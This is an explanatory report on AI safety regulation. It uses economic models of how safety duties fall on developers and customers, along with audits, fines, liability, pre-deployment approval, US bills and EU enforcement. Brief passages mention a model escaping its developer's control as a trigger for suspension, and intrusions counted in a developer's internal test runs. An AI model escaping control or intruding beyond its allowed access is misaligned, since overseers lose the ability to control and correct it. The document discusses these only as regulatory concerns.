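In this case, any customer-only standard between 0.375 and 0.50 backfires. Below 0.375, the developer would lose more revenue by neglecting safety than it would save. Above 0.50, the standard requires more than the parties would have done anyway, so safety rises. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard for customers backfires whenever both parties receive part of the revenue. A revised version of their paper extends the result to products that also compete on performance, provided that both parties would have invested in both safety and performance without a rule.

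A developer might save money by cutting outside safety audits, an example from PYMNTS's account of the research, *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe*.

### What a better-placed standard does

A standard that applies only to the developer never backfires in this model, but it may achieve less than a standard for both. When the developer has to reach 0.50, the customer still adds its usual 0.25, so the product's safety reaches only 0.75. The developer also earns less than without the rule.

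A strict standard for the customer alone can raise safety to 1.00, but the developer then does just enough to keep the customer. The customer makes no profit, so it would drop the product if its costs were slightly higher than the developer expected.

With standards of 0.50 for the developer and 1.00 for the customer, safety doubles and both parties earn more than they did without a rule. Each had been underinvesting because half the benefit of its work went to the other. The law makes both parties' promises to do more credible. Without it, the customer, which moves last, would have gained by breaking its promise.

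Regulating both parties isn't enough if the developer's standard is too low, as the fifth row shows. The formulas suggest requiring the developer to do at least as much as it would have done without any rule. The customer's usual contribution then keeps the product at or above its old level. A regulator can't observe what a developer would have done, but it could start from the testing behind the developer's previous model.

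The result depends on customers being able to make up for anything the developer leaves out, and often they can't. In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East), Laufer describes a firm that builds software to summarize doctors' notes. The firm can validate the summaries and monitor errors, but it can't easily find weaknesses inherited from the underlying model. If the law required the product to be free of such weaknesses, the firm couldn't comply alone, and a developer that did nothing would lose the sale.

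The model also assumes that customers obey the rule, and weak enforcement could make the outcome worse. In the worked case, if the standard is 0.49 and the developer thinks there is a 60% chance that the customer will comply, the developer would cut its own level from 0.25 to 0.10. The product would then reach 0.49 if the customer complied, but only 0.35 if the customer ignored the law. If a legislature gives customers a duty that nobody enforces, both parties may therefore provide less safety.

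### When customers cut back because the developer does more

Tsoy models a developer that sells access to several competing customers, such as the travel agencies described earlier. The developer first decides how much safety training to do. Each customer then negotiates an access fee, decides how much training to add, and competes for business. Both parties can buy training examples, but the customer's examples fit its own work better. If the developer trains on n examples, they are worth n^ρ of the customer's, where ρ is between zero and one. Each customer then adds

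k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ).

Here k_m is the total amount of safety training at which another example would cost the customer more than it saved in accidents. It is given by

k_m = (β × b × A / λ)^(1/(1 + β)),

where b is the accident cost that training can reduce, β measures how quickly training reduces it, A is how strongly the customer's profit responds to its costs, and λ is the price of one of its examples. The customer aims for k_m in total, so it buys only what the developer hasn't already supplied. If the developer has supplied more than k_m, the customer buys nothing.

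Suppose there are 20 customers, each with a target of 1,000 examples. An example costs a customer $100 and the developer $1, and ρ is 0.5. (These figures are invented, and separate from the skipped-test example.)

| Developer's examples | Worth to each customer | Added by each customer | Total safety training | Cost to all parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | $1.25 million |
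| 640,000 | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | $1.04 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | $1.00 million |
| 1,440,000 | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 | $1.44 million |

When the developer does more, total safety stays the same until the developer passes the customers' target, and then it rises. In the first three rows, this extra work only saves customers money.

The developer receives only part of that saving, through higher fees. If it charges a flat fee and captures half the gains, it stops at 250,000 examples. At that point, one more example would cost the developer $1 and save the 20 customers a total of $2, of which the developer would receive $1. The cheapest way to reach the same safety level is for the developer to train on a million examples. The customers would gladly pay for that as a group, but each negotiates only its own fee.

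The developer invests more in safety when it charges a subscription than when it charges by use, because usage fees raise the cost of each sale and leave the developer with less of the gain from safer models.

Competition pushes customers to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's combined profits, since a safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and helps it take business from rivals. But competition also lowers profits, so each customer has less to gain from safety and may aim for a lower level of it.

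### What Tsoy's model implies for regulation

A minimum standard for customers has no effect if it is below their target. In the invented figures, a standard of 800 would change nothing. A standard of 1,200 would raise safety. The developer would still train on 250,000 examples, but each customer would have to add 700 instead of 500, which would cost customers an extra $400,000 in total.

Auditing the developer against a minimum standard of 640,000 examples would reduce total spending by $210,000 without making the product any safer. Raising safety to 1,200 would require a standard of 1.44 million examples. This would still be cheaper than a standard of 1,200 for customers, because one developer's work serves all 20 of them. Tsoy warns, though, that standards strict enough to eliminate profits could drive the developer from the market or lead customers to stop using AI.

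Fines make each accident more expensive, which raises customers' target. If doubling the training data halves the accident cost (β = 1), doubling b raises the target by about 41%, from 1,000 to 1,414. Fines cost the regulator little, but they reduce profits and may slow adoption.

A subsidy raises safety most when it goes to the party whose spending determines the total. Halving the price of customers' examples would raise their safety target from 1,000 to 1,414, although the developer would cut back to 62,500 examples because its examples would save customers less money. If the subsidy halved the developer's cost instead, the developer would train on a million examples, customers would add none, and safety would stay at 1,000. Once customers add no examples, only a subsidy to the developer can raise total safety.

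In Tsoy's model, moving existing liability from customers to the developer changes neither safety nor profits, because the developer recovers the cost through higher fees. Adding new liability raises safety when training can prevent most accidents, but may lower it when training can't, because the liability then mainly makes AI less profitable.

Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, with audits that work and fines large enough that everyone complies. But the hypothetical developer in the skipped-test example has only a 15% chance of being caught, so a standard alone might not change what it does. The model also excludes catastrophic risk, and in its basic version nobody has a reason to prevent harm to third parties that doesn't affect customers.

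### Why the models disagree

Tsoy finds no backfiring and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues simplifying costs and not modelling competition and bargaining directly. The cost assumptions do explain much of the difference. Laufer and colleagues assume that each unit of safety earns the same revenue but costs more than the last, so the customer adds a fixed amount to whatever safety it receives. Tsoy assumes that each example costs the same but prevents fewer accidents than the last, so the customer adds only enough examples to reach a fixed total.

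If the developer neglects safety, the customers in Tsoy's paper make up the shortfall without a law, so a weak standard gives the developer no new opportunity. In Laufer and colleagues' paper, the customer makes up none of the shortfall unless a law forces it to do more, so even a standard below the usual level can change the developer's choice.

Bargaining also matters, mainly because of its timing. Laufer and colleagues let the parties choose their revenue shares after learning the rule. They simulated 49,686 combinations of rules and revenue shares under three theories of bargaining and found backfiring under all three. In the worked case, a standard of 0.49 still lowers safety to 0.49 if the parties choose the split that maximizes their joint profit, which gives the developer about 88% of revenue and leaves the customer breaking even. But a standard of 0.40 no longer backfires, because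 the parties would do better to give the developer just under 40%, and at that share the developer prefers to keep investing.

In these simulations, the parties agree on the split before the developer invests, so the developer is not rewarded afterwards for saving the customer work. In Tsoy's paper, the parties set the fee after the developer has invested, and a better model brings a higher fee. If the parties in Laufer and colleagues' worked case negotiated a flat fee after the investment and shared the gains equally, no standard below the unregulated safety level would backfire, even with the original costs. Either of Tsoy's assumptions, on costs or on timing, is therefore enough to prevent the backfire in that case.

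Competition seems less important. It changes how much safety the customers in Tsoy's paper want, but each customer would make up a shortfall no matter how much its rivals spent.

Data on customers' behaviour could help to settle the disagreement. When a developer releases an AI model that does noticeably better or worse on safety tests, researchers could check whether customers change their own testing and review. In Tsoy's model, customers do less after an improvement and more after a decline. In the simplest version of Laufer and colleagues' model, they change nothing unless a rule forces them to. Contracts would show whether customers agree prices before or after they can judge the AI model's safety. Tsoy's timing better fits a large bank that negotiates when a finished model comes out, while Laufer and colleagues' better fits a software firm with a long-term revenue-sharing deal.

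The most direct evidence would be developers' safety spending before and after a rule for customers takes effect. Total spending would be weak evidence, because a developer serves many industries and countries with the same AI model. Spending on work for one regulated industry, such as medical testing, would be more informative. Laufer stresses that the theoretical model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law, and Tsoy's results are also theoretical.

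Until such data exist, a legislature that regulates customers would be wise to set a safety minimum for developers too. If Tsoy is right, a moderate minimum still moves some of the work to the party that can do it more cheaply, and if Laufer and colleagues are right, it prevents the developer from leaving the work to customers.

### Who should bear which duty

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) applies a similar principle to AI, advising policymakers to identify the harm precisely and then the actor best placed to prevent it. Laufer objects to looking for a single best actor because several companies contribute to a product's safety and each responds to what the law requires of the others. Both views are easier to apply to one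 harm at a time than to "AI safety" as a whole. For each harm, a regulator can ask who could prevent it more cheaply, who could foresee it, and who could pay for it.

| Harm | Cheaper to prevent | Better able to see | Able to pay | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot misstates one agency's cancellation terms | Customer | Customer | Usually the customer | Customer |
| A model gives bad legal advice at many agencies | Developer | Customers see cases, the developer can see the pattern | Developer | Developer, with customers reporting faults |
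| Hiring software unfairly rejects applicants | Both, at different stages | Customer, from its hiring records | Large employers and the developer | Both |
| A model helps an outsider plan a cyberattack | Developer | Developer | Developer, up to its assets | Developer |

The number of customers often determines who can prevent a harm more cheaply. In the invented figures for Tsoy's model, the developer would spend $1.44 million to supply all the training for a safety level of 1,200. Doing it all themselves would cost 20 customers $2.4 million in total, but two customers only $240,000. This is a reason to make developers responsible for faults that appear in every industry, and customers responsible for those that depend on a particular use.

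The duty to spot harm is harder to assign when a model is general-purpose. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that policymakers designed many of their tools for AI systems with a single task. The developer of a system that only screens job applicants knows what to test, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee every use, and a customer often can't tell what the developer tested. The developer should therefore have to give customers its test results, and customers should have to report faults to the developer.

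The party that can prevent a harm may not be able to pay for it. A small travel agency might be the only one able to check its chatbot's answers about refunds, yet go bankrupt after one large claim. Making the developer liable too would protect travellers, and the developer could recover the cost through its fees. Tsoy finds that such a shift leaves safety unchanged, but this result assumes that the developer and the customer can also agree on how much safety work the customer will do. If the developer can't check that work and charges every agency the same fee, a careless agency pays no more than a careful one. In that case, the agency should keep some of the liability, but no more than it can pay.

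## Choosing the mix of audits, penalties and customer protection

Audits, penalties and customers' precautions affect one another, so an enforcer that sets each separately may overspend on one and neglect another. Burnat and Davidson's model of a developer, a customer and a regulator combines all three. It also shows how a developer can meet every visible requirement and still do too little to prevent harm.

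### How lock-in leads to proxy compliance

In Burnat and Davidson's model, the developer moves first. It chooses its auditability (t), which is how much outsiders can check through documentation and access, and its mitigation (x), which is the work that makes harm less likely. The customer sees both, decides whether to adopt the system, and chooses how closely to monitor it (m). If harm follows, the regulator needs usable evidence to penalize the developer.

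In the paper's worked example, the chance of harm is 60% without mitigation, and

chance of harm = 0.6 − x

chance of evidence = 1 − e^(−t − m).

The developer's expected penalty is

(0.6 − x) × (chance of evidence + Δ),

where Δ is the extra exposure that comes from audits the developer can't obstruct. Mitigation costs x²/2, so each improvement costs more than the last. Auditability and monitoring have costs of the same form.

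A harmed customer loses 1. If there is evidence, the customer can recover a share 1/(1 + s) of that loss, where s measures lock-in, the cost of moving to another developer. The customer recovers half its loss when s is 1 and a tenth when s is 9.

Suppose a travel agency has built its booking software, stored instructions and staff training around one developer's chatbot. Even if the agency documents a fault, the developer knows that it can't easily leave. The evidence is therefore of little use to the agency, so it checks less often. With less evidence, the developer's expected penalty falls, and it does less mitigation.

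The developer's auditability, t, doesn't fall, because customers adopt the system only if t reaches a minimum, which is 0.2 in the example. The developer doesn't exceed the minimum because doing so would cost money and produce more evidence against it. The result is proxy compliance, in which the developer meets the visible requirement but does less to reduce harm than would be best for society. Its paperwork looks the same whether it does a lot of mitigation or very little. As evidence that this happens, Burnat and Davidson cite *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which documented widespread partial compliance.

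| Setting | Lock-in, s | Audit exposure, Δ | Customer's monitoring | Developer's mitigation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in, no independent audit | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier switching only | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Easier switching and independent audit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

Easier switching reduces expected harm by about 27%, and adding the audit (last row) eliminates it. The audit would also eliminate the harm without easier switching. With these settings, the developer's mitigation equals its total exposure to penalties. The minimum auditability gives it an exposure of about 0.18 even if the customer never monitors. Audits add another 0.42, which brings mitigation to 0.60, enough to remove all the harm at any level of lock-in.

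Lock-in still matters when audits are weaker. With an audit exposure of 0.2, the same equations give an expected harm of 0.19 under high lock-in and 0.14 with easier switching. If the penalty were about 3.3 times as large, the developer would eliminate the harm without any independent audit.

All these numbers are illustrative, and Burnat and Davidson didn't estimate them from data. They treat audit exposure as an index, so a value of 0.42 doesn't mean a 42% chance of getting caught. Audits that merely look rigorous add almost nothing to Δ, and Burnat and Davidson warn that audits can become another form of proxy compliance because auditors and developers may both benefit from looking rigorous.

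The model differs from the skipped-test example in two ways that affect how far its results apply. In the model, the regulator penalizes the developer only after harm, not for skipping a test. Customers also decide whether to buy based only on the paperwork, so they can't reduce the developer's gain by refusing an untested AI model. Buyers who insist on seeing real test results should do more good than the model implies.

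### Completing the invented example

In the invented example, cautious buyers have reduced the developer's gain, G, from $300 million to $200 million, and the maximum European fine for this developer is $600 million. The detection probability, p, therefore has to be at least one third.

Customers' reports create an independent 10% chance of a sanction, so audits have to supply a probability a such that

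1 − (1 − a) × 0.90 = 1/3.

This gives a value of about 0.26. Audits currently supply 0.15. Auditing every launch at the same depth would raise that to 0.25, which is slightly too low because the expected fine would be $195 million, $5 million less than the gain.

Audits therefore also have to be more thorough. If auditors examine every launch, they need to find about 52% of violations instead of 50%. If they still examine only 60% of launches, they need to find 86% of the violations in those launches. With ten launches a year and audits at roughly $4 million each, the first plan costs a little over $40 million. The second is cheaper if each of its six audits costs less than about $7 million.

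The next table changes one thing at a time and leaves everything else at its starting level. The last column shows the results if the gain, G, is twice as large, which is well within the range of uncertainty.

| What changes (invented example) | Starting level | Needed if G is $200 million | Needed if G is $400 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | $600 million | $851 million | $1.7 billion |
| Launches audited | 60% | Not enough even at 100% | Not enough even at 100% |
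| Violations found when audited | 50% | 86% | Not enough even at 100% |
| Findings that lead to a sanction | 50% | 86% | Not enough even at 100% |
| Chance of a sanction from customers' reports | 10% | 22% | 61% |

Doubling the gain to $400 million makes deterrence more than twice as difficult. Even if auditors examined every launch and found every violation, the detection probability would be only 0.55, because half the findings would still end without a sanction. The expected fine would then be $330 million, which is less than the gain. The legislature would have to raise the fine to at least $727 million, or the enforcer would have to win more cases. If auditors examined every launch and found 90% of violations, 70% of findings would have to end in a sanction.

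The plan for the smaller gain also depends heavily on customers. If their reports added nothing, auditors would have to examine every launch and find two thirds of the violations. If customers also stopped refusing untested models, the gain would return to $300 million and auditors would have to find every violation. An enforcer that can't confirm how customers behave should plan for the stricter case, especially since the figures above make violations only just unprofitable.

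### When the instruments reinforce or replace each other

Audits and penalties reinforce each other because the expected penalty is the probability of detection, p, times the fine. Adding $100 million to the fine raises the expected penalty by $15 million when p is 0.15, but by $33 million when p is one third. Strengthening either audits or fines therefore achieves little when the other is very weak. Once the expected penalty is large enough to deter violations, though, one can substitute for the other, and the enforcer can relax whichever is more expensive.

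Customers' refusals are most valuable when detection is unlikely. Each $10 million they take off the developer's gain lowers the necessary fine by $67 million when the probability of detection is 0.15, and by $30 million when it is one third.

Customers' reports partly replace audits because both may catch the same violation. The independent 10% chance that customers report a violation adds 8.5 percentage points to p when audits alone give 0.15, but only 5 points when they give 0.50. In Burnat and Davidson's model, customers also monitor less when audits improve. This is harmless if, as in the model, they do so because the developer has made the system safer, but it is a problem if they merely assume that the regulator is checking.

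Easier switching helps most where customers suffer the harm themselves and know how to look for it, as with a hospital that already reviews its own records. It does little where the harm falls on outsiders. If the customer in the worked example bore none of the harm, it would not monitor, and expected harm would be 0.42 however easy it was to leave. In such cases, deterrence has to come mostly from independent audits. Easier switching also leads customers to spend more on monitoring, so Burnat and Davidson don't claim that it always makes society better off.

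Rules for customers need particular care because holding customers to a weak standard may lead the developer to do less about safety, as discussed in the section on dividing safety duties.

### Which instrument to raise first

A legislature can raise the maximum fine without hiring inspectors, so raising it is a sensible first step if developers can pay more and courts will uphold the higher fine. In the invented example, a maximum of about 4.3% of turnover would be enough to deter unsafe deployment at the starting level of audits. Raising the maximum matters even more in the United States, where maximum fines are smaller than the gain from unsafe deployment.

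A regulator can't change the maximum penalty itself, so it should look next at how often its findings lead to sanctions. Raising that share from 50% to 86% has the same effect as raising the share of violations that auditors find by the same amount, and may cost less. If the regulator already wins most of its cases, it should improve its audits first.

A large buyer can refuse to buy from a developer that doesn't provide test results, even though it cannot impose fines. It can also require the right to export its data and customized settings. Both measures cost the buyer something, but they can take effect with its next contract, without waiting for a change in the law.

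Investigating only after harm occurs is cheaper still. Shavell (2012) points out in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* that a regulator normally checks compliance whether or not harm occurs, while a court applying a negligence rule examines a defendant's care only after harm. Suppose 100 developers skip the test and three have serious accidents. At $4 million per investigation, examining all 100 costs $400 million, while examining only those three costs $12 million. But the penalty then has to be large enough to deter the other 97 as well, and the investigation comes too late for the people already hurt.

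### When no feasible combination deters

To check whether deterrence is feasible, an enforcer can multiply the highest detection probability it could achieve by the largest penalty it could collect. If the product is below G, no mix of audits and penalties will satisfy the deterrence condition. Suppose a start-up would gain $300 million by skipping the test but has only $500 million in assets. Even with perfect audits, if only half of all findings lead to a sanction, the expected penalty is at most $250 million, which is less than the start-up would gain.

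Deterrence is infeasible when the developer can't pay the penalty, when the enforcer can't get the evidence, or when customers and regulators together catch too few violations. A low legal maximum doesn't make deterrence infeasible, because the legislature can raise it. Deterrence may also be inadequate even when the expected penalty exceeds the gain from a violation, because a developer might underestimate the penalty or take the risk anyway. Even one such mistake may be unacceptable if the resulting harm is catastrophic and irreversible.

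*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares making people pay for the harm they cause with regulating what they do beforehand. The choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. For AI, knowledge and running costs often favour liability, since the developer knows its model best and courts have to act only after an accident. Regulation has the advantage when the harm is so large that the developer couldn't pay for it, or so hard to trace that the developer might escape a lawsuit.

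A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), turns the comparison into a model. A party spends x on care and has an accident with probability P(x), which would do harm h. The best level of care for society minimizes x + P(x) × h. Under liability, victims sue with probability q and can collect no more than the party's assets, y, so the party instead minimizes

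x + P(x) × q × min(h, y).

Under liability, a party takes too little care if victims might not sue or if its assets don't cover the harm. Under regulation, every party must meet the same standard before starting, because the regulator doesn't know how much harm each could do. The best single standard suits the average party, so it demands too much of low-risk parties and too little of high-risk ones.

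Suppose there are two developers that could do $900 million and $8.1 billion of harm, and both could pay in full. If a developer spends x million dollars on care, its accident probability is 1/(10 + x), which falls from 10% with no spending to 1% at $90 million. (These figures are invented, and separate from the skipped-test example.)

| Arrangement | Low-risk developer's care | High-risk developer's care | Total cost of care and expected harm |
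|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | $20 million | $80 million | $220 million |
| Liability, victims sue half the time | $11 million | $54 million | $235 million |
| One standard for both | $57 million | $57 million | $248 million |
| Standard plus liability, victims sue half the time | $20 million | $54 million | $231 million |
| Liability, victims sue 15% of the time | $2 million | $25 million | $336 million |

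When victims sue half the time, liability works better than regulation, and combining them works better still. The regulator can then lower its standard from $57 million to $20 million, because liability makes the high-risk developer do more than the standard requires. When victims sue only 15% of the time, liability alone is far worse than a uniform standard. Adding liability to the standard then has no benefit, because the best standard is again $57 million and neither developer would exceed it.

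The published version, Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), stresses that using both liability and regulation is generally best for society. The main exception is when the threat of liability is too weak to add anything. An enforcer whose best combination of p and F falls far short of G is in much the same position and has to control the release directly.

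### The case for approval before deployment

Shavell's regulator requires parties to meet its standard before they start, but the model assumes that they comply. An approval scheme is one way to make them comply. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating the most capable AI models, defines it as a scheme in which a company can't legally sell a product, or sometimes even develop it, until a regulator has accepted experimental evidence of its safety.

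The United States adopted an approval scheme for new drugs after a mass poisoning. In 1937, the drug company S.E. Massengill sold a liquid medicine for strep throat after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. The medicine contained a poisonous chemical used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The next year, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug.

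The AI scheme in *Certified Safe* is based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. A developer planning to use more than a set amount of computing would need permission before training. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on a list of requirements and an experiment to test each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments, and the regulator would verify the results and state the conditions for deployment. Safety and security duties would continue after release.

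Approval has its greatest advantage where harm is too large to compensate. The October 2026 Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds depend on someone being able to pay for the harm afterwards, which nobody can do after a catastrophe. Approval also doesn't require anyone to estimate G.

Requiring approval also changes who has to produce the evidence. Under audits and penalties, the enforcer has to discover and prove that a test is missing, whereas under approval the developer has to show the result to get permission. A developer can still launch without permission, but the launch is public and the missing certificate is easy to prove. If that raised the detection probability to 0.9 in the invented example, the $600 million fine would deter any developer whose gain was below $540 million. Rivals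 would face the same requirement, so a developer that waited would have less reason to fear losing its lead.

Approval also suits the industry in some respects. *Certified Safe* notes that few models would need review, because training is so expensive, and that developers build models in similar stages at which a regulator could intervene.

The case for requiring approval is much weaker for internal use, where violations are hardest to detect. *Certified Safe* lists unapproved use inside the company first among the scheme's difficulties. Requiring approval could even make evasion more tempting, because a developer that evades it avoids the entire review, not just one test. The proposal therefore calls for better ways to track large-scale computing and stronger protection for whistleblowers. Without these measures, approval would control internal use less effectively than sales.

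### Delay, capture and error

Review delays even safe models. In the invented example, early sales bring in about $4.3 million of profit a day, so a 180-day review would cost the developer roughly $770 million, besides what customers lose by waiting. A model might also be out of date by the time it went on sale. The FDA's history shows how hard it is to choose a deadline. The 1938 law gave the agency 60 days to reject a drug, and Congress extended this to 180 in 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad.

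Capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. The risk is serious in AI because only a few developers have the necessary expertise, so the regulator would have to hire from them and rely on their explanations. Established developers might also welcome expensive requirements that keep new competitors out.

Aviation provides both the best argument for approval and a warning about regulatory capture. *Certified Safe* counts only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, despite more than ten million flights a year. But that count excludes two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, which killed 346 people. The FAA had certified the aircraft after letting Boeing's employees do much of the certification work. An AI regulator short of engineers would be tempted to rely on developers' employees in the same way.

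A regulator could also be wrong. *Certified Safe* concedes that the regulator would have to write a complete list of requirements and find a reliable experiment for each, and that the amount of computing used in training may be a poor guide to which models are dangerous. Shavell's uniform standard has a similar fault, because it burdens safe developers and lets riskier ones do too little.

The cost of error depends on how common unsafe models are. Suppose ten of every 100 models are unsafe, and the approval process rejects 80% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. It would block eight unsafe models and nine safe ones, and approve two unsafe ones. If each wrongly rejected model lost six months of sales worth $770 million, the nine wrong rejections would cost about $6.9 billion. To justify that cost, the process would have to prevent about $870 million of harm for each unsafe model it blocked,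 and more if the legislature also counted the cost of delaying models that passed.

Few ordinary faults would justify that. A chatbot that misstates cancellation terms wouldn't, but a two-percentage-point increase in the chance of a $50 billion accident would, because it adds an average of $1 billion in harm. Approval therefore makes most sense for a short list of extreme hazards, with audits and penalties covering the rest. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a review of proposals for AI systems that obey the law, describes a similar mix. It reports that penalties after the fact often fail in high-stakes settings where detection is hard, but that full approval may be too burdensome to require everywhere. For some systems, developers could instead disclose safety features or submit to public evaluation.

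### Alternatives that stop short of approval

Some proposals aim to encourage safety without giving the state a veto. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes protecting developers from lawsuits over users' misuse of their models if they join a private oversight scheme. Developers would still be liable for harm from their own internal use and for breaking other laws. Under a weaker version, courts would presume that a participating developer wasn't at fault unless the victim showed otherwise.

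This could make more developers accept audits, but it does so by reducing F. If the private overseers are lenient, the developer gets legal protection in exchange for proxy compliance, and deterrence may be weaker than before.

Insurers could also act as overseers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that liability without fault generally helps insurers to regulate developers. It also suggests that there is a reason to make developers more liable for the kinds of harm that insurers are very good at reducing. Oversight by insurers would probably work better for frequent, moderate losses than for a catastrophe, which insurers, like developers, might not be able to pay for.

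American legislators have mostly considered powers to stop a dangerous model rather than a requirement for approval. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The government would also license independent organizations to assess developers, and could revoke the licence of an assessor whose work proved unreliable. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes such independent checks, regards this power to revoke licences as one of the bill's strengths, but also wants the government to be able to act before a catastrophe is imminent.

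Anthropic's draft bill would set a higher bar by requiring a federal judge's order. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and that no other federal agency could suspend a model. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* says the developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. As in Illinois, the evaluator would still want the developer to hire it again.

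The US government can already interrupt access to a model without an approval law. According to The News International, Anthropic said that US export controls stopped access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 and that access resumed on 1 July. But export controls serve a different purpose and do not replace a safety standard that developers can read in advance.

None of these federal proposals had become law by late November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, after an election that gave Democrats majorities in both houses. The new version would reportedly override only less strict state laws. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that California published its own recommendations on 18 November, including safety standards,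 continuing oversight and emergency powers.

If the government has the power to stop dangerous models, it has to prove that a model is dangerous, while requiring its approval makes every release wait for a decision. A legislature could avoid much of both problems by requiring developers to run set tests and file the results before launch, and letting a court stop any launch without them. In the invented example, the court would only have to check whether the developer had filed the results, not whether the model was safe. A developer could still file results from a weak or fabricated test, so auditors would have to check a random sample of the filings.

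## Checking whether the regime deters

Suppose the enforcer in the invented example audits 60% of launches, finds half the violations in them, and records three violations for every 100 launches. Developers are then committing about ten. A few years later, the enforcer records only one. Developers may have cut their violations to about three per 100 launches, or they may still commit ten and hide them so well that an audit finds only one in six. The enforcer's records would be the same in both cases, so it needs other evidence to tell whether developers are complying or hiding their violations better.

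### Telling compliance from blindness

The enforcer can estimate how often launches break the rule from random audits, but not from targeted ones, because it chooses those launches for already looking suspicious. If 40 random audits turn up two violations and auditors catch half of the violations in the launches they audit, the best estimate is that 10% of launches break the rule.

Small samples can be badly misleading. Even if half of all launches broke the rule, ten audits of that quality would all come back clean about 6% of the time. Forty clean audits would still be consistent with a violation rate of up to 14%, at the 95% confidence level, and collecting them would take four years at ten launches a year. An enforcer can get an answer sooner by sampling something more numerous than launches, such as individual required tests or internal deployments.

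The estimate also depends on how much auditors miss, which an enforcer can measure by planting faults. For example, with a developer's agreement, the enforcer could remove a few test results from the files before an audit and count how many of the gaps the auditors report.

Independent re-tests check whether developers' published claims are true. The enforcer picks some claims at random and pays another team to repeat the tests behind them. Competent teams will sometimes get different results, but honest differences should favour the developer about half the time. If ten re-tests differ from the published figures, and in nine cases the published figure is the more favourable one, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because chance alone would produce a split that favourable only about 1% of the time.

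Comparing reports from different people can help estimate how many incidents nobody reports. Suppose developers report 30 incidents in a year, customers and staff report 20, and 12 are on both lists. Developers have then reported 60% of the incidents that customers and staff reported. If they reported the same share of all incidents, there were 50 in total, and nobody reported 12 of them. The true total is probably higher, because conspicuous incidents are likely to reach both lists, which makes the developers' share look larger than it is.

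Changing the audit rate tests deterrence more directly, but the result is easy to misread because more audits uncover more violations even if nobody behaves differently. In the invented example, raising the audit rate from 60% to 90% with no change in behavior would raise recorded violations from 3 to 4.5 per 100 launches. If recorded violations stay at 3, developers are committing about a third fewer. The enforcer has to announce the change, since developers can't respond to audits they don't expect, and keep the audits equally deep. There are too few leading developers to compare randomly chosen groups, but an enforcer could randomly vary the audit rate between types of test.

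### Signs of failure

Each sign in the table could also have a harmless cause, which the enforcer should rule out first.

| Failure | Sign | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy compliance | Developers file every document, but the incident rate doesn't fall | Better monitoring reveals incidents that used to go unnoticed |
| Fines have become a running cost | A developer pays and then repeats the violation | The rule is unclear |
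| Developers conceal more | After penalties rise, developers report fewer incidents while customers and staff report as many as before | Outsiders have become readier to report |
| Work moves out of reach | Models stay in internal use for longer, or launch first in other countries | Developers are testing for longer, or demand is greater abroad |
| Auditors are too lenient | An auditor passes every client, but a second team finds violations | The violations began after the first audit |
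| Safe products are late | Most delayed models pass review without any changes | Developers fixed the faults before applying |

Incident counts mean little unless they are divided by use. If incidents double while use triples, the rate falls by a third. For internal work, incidents can be divided by the number of test runs. Anthropic's July review found three intrusions in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000, and the company could repeat that calculation every year.

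Some of these failures can hide others. If a higher penalty makes developers conceal more incidents, recorded incidents fall, and a regulator that looked only at its own files would conclude that the penalty had worked. Reports from customers and staff are the best protection against this mistake, because the developer doesn't write them.

### What the European requests show

The EU's AI Office can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It gained these powers on 2 August 2026 and started by asking for documents. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. The European Commission, which the office belongs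 to, confirmed on 1 September that the requests had gone to more than 30 providers, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Some concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and transparency, and went especially to companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks or hadn't published summaries of their training data.

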